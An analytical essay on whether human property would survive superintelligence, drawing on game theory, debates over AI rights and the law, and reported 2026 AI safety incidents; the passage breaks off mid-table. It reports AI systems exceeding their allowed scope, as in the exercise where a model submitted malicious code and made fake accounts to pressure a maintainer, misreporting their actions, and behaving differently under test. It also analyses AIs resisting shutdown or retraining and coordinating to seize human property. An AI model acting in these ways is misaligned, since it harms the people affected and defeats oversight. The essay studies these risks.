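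The commenter could add that the claims depend on one another. A moral truth that could move any mind, even a machine with no human instincts, would probably have to be very abstract and impartial. It might be about suffering or about fairness between rational agents, and it is hard to see why it would include existing property rights. On this view, 10% is too high in exactly the cases where a superintelligence acts on moral truths. This is a good point, and it could easily lower the result by a factor of ten, to 1 in 12,500. Lowering it by another factor of 80 would require an argument that nobody in the thread gave.

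Finally, one in a million was a fair way to say that the moral route made no difference to the discussion, and the commenter never offered it as a calibrated estimate. Even a probability of 1 in 1,250 for the moral route would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the commenter's 1 or 2% for the institutional route.

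## Would self-interest make AIs respect human property?

AIs without moral convictions might still leave human property alone if they would lose more than they gained by taking it. Hume thought people had come to respect one another's possessions for much the same reason. Many animal species, without laws, respect the claim of whoever already occupies a territory. Gintis (2007) calls this "natural" private property in *The evolution of private property*. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith helped develop a simple model of when such respect can last.

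### When respecting owners pays

In the model, two equally strong animals meet over a territory that is worth V to whichever gets it. An animal that fights and loses suffers an injury, which costs it C. Each animal follows one of three strategies:

- Hawk always fights.
- Dove threatens but never fights, and gives way to an opponent that does.
- Bourgeois fights like a Hawk if it already holds the territory, and behaves like a Dove if the other animal holds it.

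When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. Each animal in a contest is the owner half the time. A Hawk that meets a Bourgeois therefore has to fight in half the cases and gets the territory for nothing in the other half:

$$E(\text{Hawk against Bourgeois}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{V-C}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,V = \frac{3V-C}{4}$$

When two Bourgeois animals meet, the intruder always gives way, so they never fight and each earns V/2 on average. The table gives the average earnings of the strategy on the left when V is 4 and C is 6.

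| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

If nearly every animal is Bourgeois, a rare Hawk earns 1.5 per meeting while the others earn 2, so Hawks leave fewer offspring and die out. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable when it resists rare rivals in this way. But if an injury takes away only 1, Hawk earns 2.75 against Bourgeois, while Bourgeois still earns 2 against itself. Hawks then spread, and respect for ownership disappears. In general, Bourgeois's V/2 is larger than Hawk's (3V − C)/4 only when C is larger than V. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the same condition, that the harm from fighting must exceed the benefit of winning.

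A Bourgeois animal goes by who owns the territory, regardless of who is stronger. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross calls ownership an "uncorrelated asymmetry", meaning a difference between the two animals that has no bearing on who would win a fight. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021), which describes an experiment with human players, notes that in theory a population could just as easily settle on the reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders. So the model explains why AIs might want some rule for avoiding fights, but not why that rule would favour existing owners. If AIs agreed that an AI's claim always beats a human's, that would prevent fights between AIs equally well.

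### Owners who cannot fight back

The model also assumes that the owner is as strong as the intruder. If the intruder wins with probability *w*, fighting earns it

$$wV - (1-w)\,C$$

on average, which is more than it gets by walking away whenever *w* is above C/(V + C). With V at 4 and C at 6, that threshold is 60%. An intruder with a 99% chance of winning should fight unless an injury would cost it more than 99 times what the territory is worth. A superintelligence able to take nearly everything humans own is in that position, so the threat that deters it can't come from the human owners.

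Evidence from animals suggests that strength usually does matter. For a time the best support for the Bourgeois strategy came from the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An experimenter netted a male, waited for another to take over the patch and then released the first. The new owner always won. But later work did not confirm this, according to *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara's 2023 review of 50 years of research. When a male left its patch voluntarily and came back, it usually drove the newcomer out. Kemp and Wiklund's *Residency effects in animal contests* also found that these butterflies don't use ownership as an arbitrary way to settle contests. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they are stronger or value the territory more.

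Ownership can also fail to prevent fights if each side thinks it is the owner. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories, let other pairs move in and then released the original pairs. The fights that followed were longer and more physical than ordinary disputes, and newcomers were more likely to win the longer they had been there. Humans and AIs would probably agree on who owns a house, but they might not agree on who owns a galaxy that belongs to shareholders on paper if AIs have been working there for a century.

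Fiddler crabs are a closer analogy to humans living beside a superintelligence, because two species of very different size share a mudflat in Darwin, Australia. Each male defends a burrow. In *Territorial battles between fiddler crab species*, Clark and Backwell (2017) put one male of the larger species into each of 20 enclosures with three males of the smaller one. Within an hour, the larger male had evicted a resident in 15 of the enclosures.

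Small crabs sometimes get help from a large neighbour. *Interspecific assistance*, by Booksmythe, Jennions and Backwell, reports experiments in which large residents helped a neighbour of the smaller species in half the trials when the intruder belonged to the large species, but in only 15% when it belonged to the small one. The science journalist Susan Milius explains that the helper acts out of self-interest, because a bigger neighbour would be more trouble in later border disputes. A large crab therefore steps in only when the intruder is smaller than itself but larger than the current neighbour. The threat of intervention may matter more than the help itself. *Know thine enemy's neighbor*, by Milner, Jennions and Backwell (2011), found that a neighbour's size strongly affected whether an intruder attacked, although neighbours seldom joined in.

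A weak owner can be fairly safe if a powerful party would lose from the theft. For humans, that party would have to be AIs other than the one stealing.

### Shared law and trade

The economist Robin Hanson expected a shared legal system to give AIs an interest in respecting human property. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asked readers to imagine having to retire to another country. They would look for low prices and protection from theft, and would care much less about the locals' values. Hanson thought people should choose their future robots the same way. If robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, people with no useful skills could live comfortably on their investments.

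The law already protects retired people this way, since the police investigate a burglary whether or not the victim has a job. But Hanson's conclusion holds only if robots keep applying the same law to humans, and he did not explain why they would once they no longer needed humans.

AIs might respect human property because they want to trade with humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article by Salib and Goldstein in the *Virginia Law Review*, begins with present law, under which a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company will want to replace the first with the second. The first AI therefore has a reason to resist, and a company that expects resistance has a reason to act first.

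Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Attacking then earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1.

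Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because, as Leimar and McNamara explain, a loser with no chance of reproducing later has no reason to give up. An AI that expects its owner to delete it has just as little to lose.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, all of which companies already have. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. Contracts for ordinary goods can work, however. Humans might sell an AI some computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and do the same again next year. If each year of trade is worth *g* to the AI, and the chance that trade continues for another year is always δ, then peace is worth

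$$g + \delta g + \delta^2 g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-\delta}$$

With δ at 99%, this comes to 100 years' worth of gains, so an attack would have to bring in more than that to be worthwhile. With δ at 50%, it comes to only two years' worth.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib accepted that if both sides could see when trade would end, they would expect a war at that point, which would give each a reason to attack earlier, and so on back to the present. He also said that the argument that trade discourages war applies only to AIs of intermediate strength, because a weaker AI poses no threat and a stronger one has nothing to fear from a war.

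Trade could last longer than people expect, because it doesn't require humans to be better than AIs at anything. Salib's example is a tax lawyer who charges clients $2,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $1,000 in lost fees, so she does better to hire an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. In the same way, an AI might pay humans to sweep around its computers while it did something more valuable.

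Filan replied that the AI might find it easier to do the sweeping itself than to explain which parts of the machine a human mustn't touch. Salib agreed that this could happen, and that wages could fall too low for people to live on. Even an AI that employed human cleaners wouldn't need to let them own land. Self-interest makes peace more likely while humans and AIs are roughly matched, but it gives a superintelligence little reason to respect the property of people who have nothing to sell.

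### Owners with nothing to sell

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi drops the assumption that AIs will want human labour. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, imagines a future in which humans do no useful work and live off land and shares, while AIs earn wages and own property. If some AIs robbed the humans, the other AIs would have to wonder whether they might be next. They would save and invest less, and everyone would have less to buy.

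Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and would easily win a war. Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards.

His evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by nearly 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for all of this. More importantly, the Bolsheviks relied on the work of many of the people they robbed, and peasants who expect to lose their grain plant less of it. Taking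 property from humans who produce nothing would not reduce output in this way.

The fear of being next is therefore the important part, and a short calculation shows how strong it has to be. Suppose humans own a share *f* of all wealth, and the AIs could divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. An AI's holdings would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Suppose the robbery also raises its own chance of later losing everything from zero to *d*. It gains on average only if

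$$\frac{1-d}{1-f} > 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < f$$

If humans own 1% of everything, an AI should leave them alone if it thinks robbing them would add more than one percentage point to its own risk of losing everything. If they own half, the added risk would have to exceed 50 points. Damage to the economy would lower these thresholds. Small holdings are much safer than large ones, which is encouraging for people who want to keep their homes and savings, but less so for those who hope to own galaxies. The temptation to rob humans is also greatest at the start, when they still own nearly everything.

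### Cutting out the useless

In his interview with Assadi, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objected that AIs that took human property might have no reason to fear losing their own next. Humans would be the only owners who contributed nothing, so AIs could take their property, leave everyone who did useful work alone, and expect the remaining owners to understand the difference.

Something like this happened in Japan between 1947 and 1950, when the government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, at prices that inflation had reduced to almost nothing. Tenants kept farming, businesses kept investing, and the economy grew by about 9% a year until the early 1970s. The landlords were easy to tell apart from other owners, and their loss did not make property in general seem unsafe.

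Assadi answers that useful AIs will not stay useful. He imagines three generations of AI, from the weakest, A, to the strongest, C. The A models still have work when humans no longer do, but one day they will be obsolete too, and they will want to keep their savings. If they have helped establish a rule that those who are no longer useful lose their property, they will lose their own. The B models can expect the same, and so can the C models if anyone is working on a D. Assadi compares the rule to "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which would harm anyone who plans to retire.

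This is a good answer, but it requires progress to continue and AIs to become obsolete instead of getting upgrades. Assadi argues that if AIs can get upgrades, then perhaps humans can too. Filan thinks AIs will be easier to upgrade than humans, because their designers can plan for it, while nobody designed the brain to take new parts. An AI could also be content to go out of use without a pension, as long as its successor shared its goals. For example, a paperclip maximiser could accept being replaced by a model that makes paperclips faster.

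Even if the strongest AIs never expect to become obsolete, Assadi suggests that they would still have to worry about something like a general strike. Suppose they do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do 40%. If the strongest rob the humans, the weaker ones may demand higher wages or stop cooperating, which could cost the strongest more than the humans' property is worth. Filan pointed out that the strongest could then seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck them, and that an economy with many simple tasks would need small, cheap AIs in any case. Neither could say how vulnerable such an economy's computers would be.

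### Where AIs might draw the line

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs could respect one another's property and not ours. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his own hen concludes that he can't be trusted with a neighbour's wallet. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, AIs could view robbing humans the same way. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the human residents would take over, but hard to say when.

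A farmer who takes a hen's eggs isn't breaking a rule that also protects him, because hens have never held legal title to anything. Humans, however, own things under the same law that AIs would use. But human law has also protected some people's property and not others'. Under English common law, a woman's money and movable goods became her husband's when they married, until Parliament changed this in 1870 and 1882. Men traded, invested and grew rich under that law for centuries without fearing that they would lose their own property in the same way, because they knew they would never be wives, and AIs will know just as surely that they will never be human.

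Assadi doubts that AIs would side with each other against humans, rather than divide along one of the many other lines available. Most divisions between groups don't lead to robbery or war, and by the time AIs are strong enough, they may belong to companies and alliances that include humans. He thinks the surest way to make AIs see themselves as one side is to deny all of them rights, since slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. This is a reason to think that rights for AIs would help, but even AIs with no grievance could find it useful to unite to take human property.

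He also compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better organised and uses legal arrangements that the man may never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. This is weak evidence about self-interest, because a government stronger than Amazon would punish the theft. No government would be stronger than a superintelligence unless AIs ran it.

People don't trade with ants, which Assadi, following the researcher Katja Grace, attributes to the lack of a shared language. Ants could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. Humans would not be in the ants' position, because they can talk to AIs. Filan asked about pigs, which understand well enough that they don't want to die. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone else's life, and that most people have never considered that a stronger species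 might one day judge them by how they treated a weaker one. AIs, by contrast, will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming.

AIs might also cooperate so well that they don't need property rules that include humans. The supplement suggests that they could inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves to be easy for others to read, jointly build a new AI that represents all of them, or even merge. If an AI could look inside its partners and see that they would rob humans but never another AI, it would have no reason to be alarmed when they robbed humans.

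Assadi expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree, either because each has secrets it can't safely reveal or because neither can bind its future self. Neural networks are hard to read, even for the AIs that run on them, so a less capable AI might not find a back door that one of the builders had hidden in a jointly built enforcer. He sees no obvious use for merging.

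These obstacles are real today, but it is hard to be confident that they would stop minds far better than ours at computer science. The AIs also need to solve only one problem of cooperation, how to reassure one another that only humans will be robbed.

### Sudden arrivals and first thefts

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world, because it would have nobody to reassure. The route usually proposed to such an AI is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more computer chips. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

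Assadi thinks there may be an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data, which would hardly grow during an explosion lasting months, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%. He expects a gradual transition partly because AIs' abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, around the end of 2025, they could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Such weaknesses can disappear quickly, so they are poor evidence about what comes later. The supplement takes no position on whether one AI will dominate, which it calls a hard question.

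Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had far simpler tools than the Europeans who settled there in the early 19th century. Settlers killed many of them, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Tasmanians of Aboriginal descent still live in the state. Assadi attributes this near-total dispossession to a huge gap in technology and to the lack of a shared legal system or an authority to negotiate with. The last part seems wrong, because negotiation was possible, though nobody could make the colony keep its word. In 1846 people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria and reminded her of an agreement they had made with the colony's governor.

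Most conquerors did not take everything. Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But property rights can fail even when owners lose much less than everything. Assadi writes favourably of Thomas Jefferson's plan to teach American Indians modern farming and then take the land they no longer needed, which Assadi estimates might have been 90% of it. The wording adopted earlier requires that people keep at least half of what they owned by value, so this plan would probably not count as respect for property.

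The Cherokees took up modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States, and they had treaties. Andrew Jackson's administration removed them anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to fight instead of negotiating. He is probably right, but AIs might make similar mistakes.

Filan raised the possibility of a chain reaction. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to rob humans, and that once one has done it the others see less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is

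$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought that AIs might police one another. A larger number of AIs therefore means both more owners with a reason to protect the system and more potential thieves who could start its collapse.

### From conditions to a range

Self-interest protects human property only if several conditions all hold. The table gives three sets of illustrative estimates. Each figure applies only if the conditions above it are met and somebody builds a superintelligence.

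| Condition | Sceptical | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AIs of comparable power exist | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Change is gradual enough for AIs to own property under the same law as humans | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| AIs cannot coordinate perfectly | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| AIs see no safe line between robbing humans and robbing one another | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Humans keep at least half of their holdings | 20% | 50% | 80% |
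| All five | 1 in 5,600 | 1.8% | 31% |

The range is wide because the columns differ on every row. Weighting the sceptical column at 50%, the middle one at 40% and the favourable one at 10% gives an average of about 4%, most of which comes from the favourable column.

The sceptics have an advantage because a single dominant AI, a sudden transition, perfect coordination or a clean line would each be enough to defeat the argument, and these objections rest on fairly different premises. But the multiple-stage fallacy may make these products too low, and Assadi's own direct estimate is far more hopeful. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. People could avoid both and still lose most of what they own, but someone who shares his view would find even the favourable column too low.

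Evidence can settle some of these conditions better than others. As the technology develops, people can observe whether several AIs stay close in ability. Researchers can try to measure *r*, though Assadi describes the existing estimates as very noisy. They could also partly test coordination by letting AIs from different developers bargain over secrets, giving them access to one another's internal workings, and seeing how often they detect a planned betrayal. The results would apply directly only to the AIs in the experiment, and a superintelligence would presumably do better.

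The line between humans and AIs makes the largest difference between the columns. It is also the hardest to study, because it depends on what AIs will believe about one another's beliefs, and the game theory allows either rule. Researchers could get some evidence from a simulated economy in which AI agents accumulate savings, one group is made unproductive, and the others vote on seizing its property. They could see whether the agents refuse, and whether those that seize the property still trust one another. They would also have to check that agents who refused did so to protect their own savings, and not just because their developers had trained them to obey the law.

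## Would human institutions carry property rights over?

Courts, land registries and police forces have protected property rights through many changes of technology, and they might do so again when superintelligence arrives. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel mostly assume that they will. They examine what happens to inequality once machines can do every job.

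They argue that until now, the accumulation of capital by the rich has tended to correct itself. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiplied, each one earned its owner less and the people who could swing them earned more. Robots remove this limit because they don't need human hands. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40% in rich countries, would then rise towards 100%, and whoever started out richest and saved most would grow steadily richer than everyone else. The wealthiest 1% of American households already own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. Patel thinks the descendants of today's most patient AI investors will probably end up controlling all the galaxies.

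This follows fairly easily if machines do what their owners want and the law keeps recognising those owners, but the essay doesn't argue for either condition. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could acquire fantastic abilities and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. He also expects people to change their ideas about property if machines can supply everyone with everything.

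A reader's comment under the essay predicts that AIs will invest so much better than people that the human share of all capital will fall to roughly zero. That could happen without anyone losing anything. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, and that human wealth grows by 20% a year and AI wealth by 80%. After twenty years people are 38 times richer but own less than 3% of all wealth. Under the wording adopted earlier, this counts as respect for property, because the only test is whether people keep what they owned on the day superintelligence appeared, though people who hoped for a large share of future wealth might still feel cheated.

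### Property and power

The post that started the LessWrong thread describes property rights as entries in government databases that matter only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs, for example, had gold but couldn't defend it. Yudkowsky has said that expecting a superintelligence to care about human title deeds is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doesn't see why anyone expects ownership to survive a change this large, since historically it hasn't.

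Property rights have survived some upheavals better than others. After William of Normandy conquered England in 1066, he claimed to be the lawful heir to the throne and kept much of English law. But by the Domesday survey twenty years later, English landowners held only about a twentieth of the land, by most estimates. Owners did much better in the Industrial Revolution. The Grosvenor family acquired through a marriage in 1677 the fields that became Mayfair, and it still owns much of the area today. New machines transformed the British economy, but the state continued to enforce existing titles.

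Property rights depend on force, but judges have never had much force of their own. They rely on police officers and soldiers who could ignore them but almost never do. A superintelligence that followed instructions could also enforce judges' rulings. Whether human institutions could carry property rights over therefore depends on whether developers can make a superintelligence follow instructions, and on who gives the instructions.

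The post gives a good example of what could go wrong, in which a chief executive has secretly made a superintelligence loyal to himself. If the board then pointed out its legal right to dismiss him, it is hard to imagine that he would leave.

### A specification that includes the law

Scott Alexander replied in the thread that it would be hard for a chief executive to get into that position. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a published document that describes how they should behave. Alexander expects later versions to tell the AI to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which the government would eventually join. A company might give a good remote worker the same instructions, and Alexander doubts there will be much time to change them after AI can work like a remote worker and before it becomes superintelligent.

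The people in charge would then ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new economy would grow out of the old one. Most of them are rich under the present system and don't want to abolish it. Anyone who did would face the usual difficulties of organising a revolution.

A chief executive who wanted to rule the world could write that aim into the model's public specification, where the safety staff, the shareholders and the government would all object. Or he could train the model on a secret version, which would take months and require many people to keep quiet. Alexander compares this to a hospital director getting the staff to poison the patients he dislikes. OpenAI's safety researchers don't seem especially obedient, since by Alexander's count the last two or three teams criticised the chief executive, quit and founded competitors.

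Other participants suggested ways around these obstacles. A company's employees might refuse to help one man take over but agree to help the company do so, especially if they own shares. A coup could also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. For instance, the AI might obey whichever version of the specification carries the company's digital signature, and somebody with the key could then sign a new version at the last moment. Alexander makes a good case that one person would struggle to seize control, but his argument is weaker for a group whose members would all gain.

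The AI also might not follow the specification. A model that keeps to its rules in ordinary conversations may break them when it has a real chance to escape or take over. Alexander accepts that no current training method works in every situation. But he argues that if people survive superintelligence, somebody must have found a method that works, and it could well be one developed from today's methods. This is reasonable, but it makes the survival of property more likely only in the futures where training succeeds, and it gives no reason to think those futures are likely.

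Even an obedient AI might protect property less than owners expect. The Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of the law. An AI that followed this rule and obeyed national law wouldn't take anyone's house, but it might not stop another AI from taking it.

### The board and the share register

The commenter gave a probability of 1 or 2% to a story in which the directors of an AI company realise what they are about to own and divide it among the shareholders. This story is more specific than Alexander's.

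The comments contain enough numbers to reconstruct the estimate roughly. The commenter thought several other outcomes more likely: that AI kills everyone, that it leaves people alive but powerless, that it obeys a single ruler, or that it pursues the values humanity would hold after careful reflection. These left perhaps 20%. The commenter then seems to have given a 60% chance to the assumption that developers can control the AI's aims well enough, which brings the figure down to 12%. The directors still have to take charge of those aims and choose to divide everything by shareholding. For the result to be 1 or 2%, these two steps need a combined probability of about 8 to 17%. If each has a one in three chance, then

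$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

The commenter gave no figure for either of these steps, so one in three is only a guess that fits. Earlier in the thread, the commenter gave a probability of over 90% to the outcomes in which AI ignores property rights. That leaves less than 10% instead of 20%, which would bring the result below 0.7%.

The directors' choice to divide by shareholding is the most doubtful step. The commenter's reasons are that it is closer to their legal duty and that the shareholders elected them. The directors might also divide in proportion to their own shares, and then feel it was unfair to leave out shareholders who weren't in the room. Another participant replied that people who had just conspired to control the universe would more naturally take equal parts. Directors usually own only a small fraction of their company, so a division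 by shareholding would give almost everything to people who had no means of demanding it. Lowering the chance of this step from one in three to one in ten brings the probability of the whole story to 0.4%.

Dividing the galaxies by shareholding also wouldn't settle who keeps the houses, farms and savings people already have. Alexander's version, in which ordinary law continues, would protect more people.

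### Losing property lawfully

Every property law could stay in force while owners lost most of what they had. Taxes are one way. If an owner has to sell a fraction *t* of their holdings every year to pay a wealth tax, half is left after twenty years when

$$(1-t)^{20} = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx 3.4\%$$

Someone whose shares earn 20% a year could pay this tax out of income without selling anything, but someone whose only asset is their home would have to find the money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

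Trammell and Patel want high, progressive taxes on capital to stop inequality from growing without limit. If the money goes to other people, it still belongs to humans. Humans are in greater danger of losing their property if AIs can vote. An AI can be copied as long as there are computers to run the copies, so AIs could soon outnumber human voters, raise taxes and spend the money on more computers. Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts doesn't require letting them vote, but an AI with enough money might be able to influence taxes without voting.

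Democracy might not last anyway, since people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that some of this ability could remain widely shared. The reader who expected AIs to own all the capital responds that the usual example, an engineered virus, threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A state that feared its citizens in this way would also have a reason to want fewer of them. This objection seems right to me, and it makes voting a weak protection for property.

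Whether property rights carry over also depends on which country's law survives. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could operate almost anywhere, so capital would move to wherever taxes were lowest. If capital can double every year, the country that attracts the most could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten it militarily. Property held under any other country's law would then be secure only as far as the dominant country's government allowed.

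AIs may also write the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and expects AIs to interpret and enforce laws too. They might change rules faster than people can read them, or justify court decisions with reasoning that no human can follow. If AIs required precautions that only a machine could take, and detected every breach, a homeowner could run up fines each day for failing to guard against risks nobody had heard of.

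An AI that helps write the law might favour itself. Kolt's example is an AI that relaxes the rules on cryptocurrency so that it can trade online. In a slightly similar case, the AI company Anthropic invited its Claude models to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The document credits several of them with first drafts of some passages.

People could also lose property through contracts they don't understand. Courts can already set aside some agreements that exploit people who couldn't understand them, and the law limits what children can sign, but a superintelligence might get around such protections. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier guesses that nobody would notice some of the loopholes it found, because they would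 be beyond human comprehension. People could hire their own AIs to check contracts, but their property would then depend on those AIs being loyal.

### AIs that obey the law

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. It traces this idea to the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still responsible for it. Without this rule, employers could profit from crimes by having other people commit them. An AI that followed the same rule would refuse to help a chief executive rob the shareholders, so the proposal directly addresses the worry about coups.

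One of the two reasons Kolt gives for obeying the law is fear of punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law from the view of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. A court might punish an AI by confiscating its assets, changing it or deleting it. But companies may not want to build AIs that a court can switch off, people may be unable to switch off an AI more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter it anyway.

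The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that many people obey the law because they accept it as a standard for their own conduct. An AI that accepted the law in this way would respect property even when nobody could punish it, and might follow the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt calls it an open question whether researchers can build such an AI. They would also have to tell it apart from an AI that only acts this way when someone is checking, and AIs often find shortcuts through their developers' tests.

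Human law may also fit AIs badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and others, points out that actions that are harmless when people take them can do damage when AIs take them at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on a person's intentions. Theft, for example, usually requires dishonesty, and it is unclear how a court would establish that an AI had been dishonest.

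An AI that obeys the law protects owners only as well as the law does. It would refuse to steal a house but would help collect a tax that forced the owner to sell it.

### How well limits hold now

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team found the incident after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

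Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet and disabled its cyber safeguards.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations to find out why this happened. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. This is worrying for the institutional route, because an AI that knows it mustn't steal could still take people's property if it is good at finding reasons why a particular case isn't stealing.

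The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In the AISI exercise it was 21% of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate search of about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, which found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 120 million. An earlier search covered only the 141,000 or so transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. The largest search found the lowest rate, but it included a huge number of tasks in which the model had nothing to break into. Nobody has measured how often an AI takes something valuable when it could get away with it, which is the rate owners would want to know.

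OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. People would not want such a model to manage their savings. But OpenAI cancelled the release, and Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed safety was the reason. This is some evidence for Alexander's view that people inside a company can stop a dangerous model.

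Tests like these work only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A superintelligence would presumably recognise a test more easily than any current model, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

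The failures of 2026 are also fairly weak evidence about a superintelligence. Early versions of a technology often fail, whether or not later ones work. Suppose someone thinks failures like these were 90% likely if developers will never learn to control a superintelligence, and 70% likely if they will. Seeing the failures multiplies the odds of success by 70/90, which lowers a 35% probability of success to about 30%. Today's models have little to gain from breaking their rules, and people can still retrain them or switch them off. A superintelligence might understand its instructions much better than Mythos 5 did, but it would have far more to gain from ignoring them.

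### Adding the routes

Alexander's version of the institutional route requires four steps. The estimates below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that somebody builds a superintelligence.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers can make a superintelligence keep to written instructions | 30% |
| No person or small group takes control of it for their own benefit | 40% |
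| The law it follows still protects existing owners | 50% |
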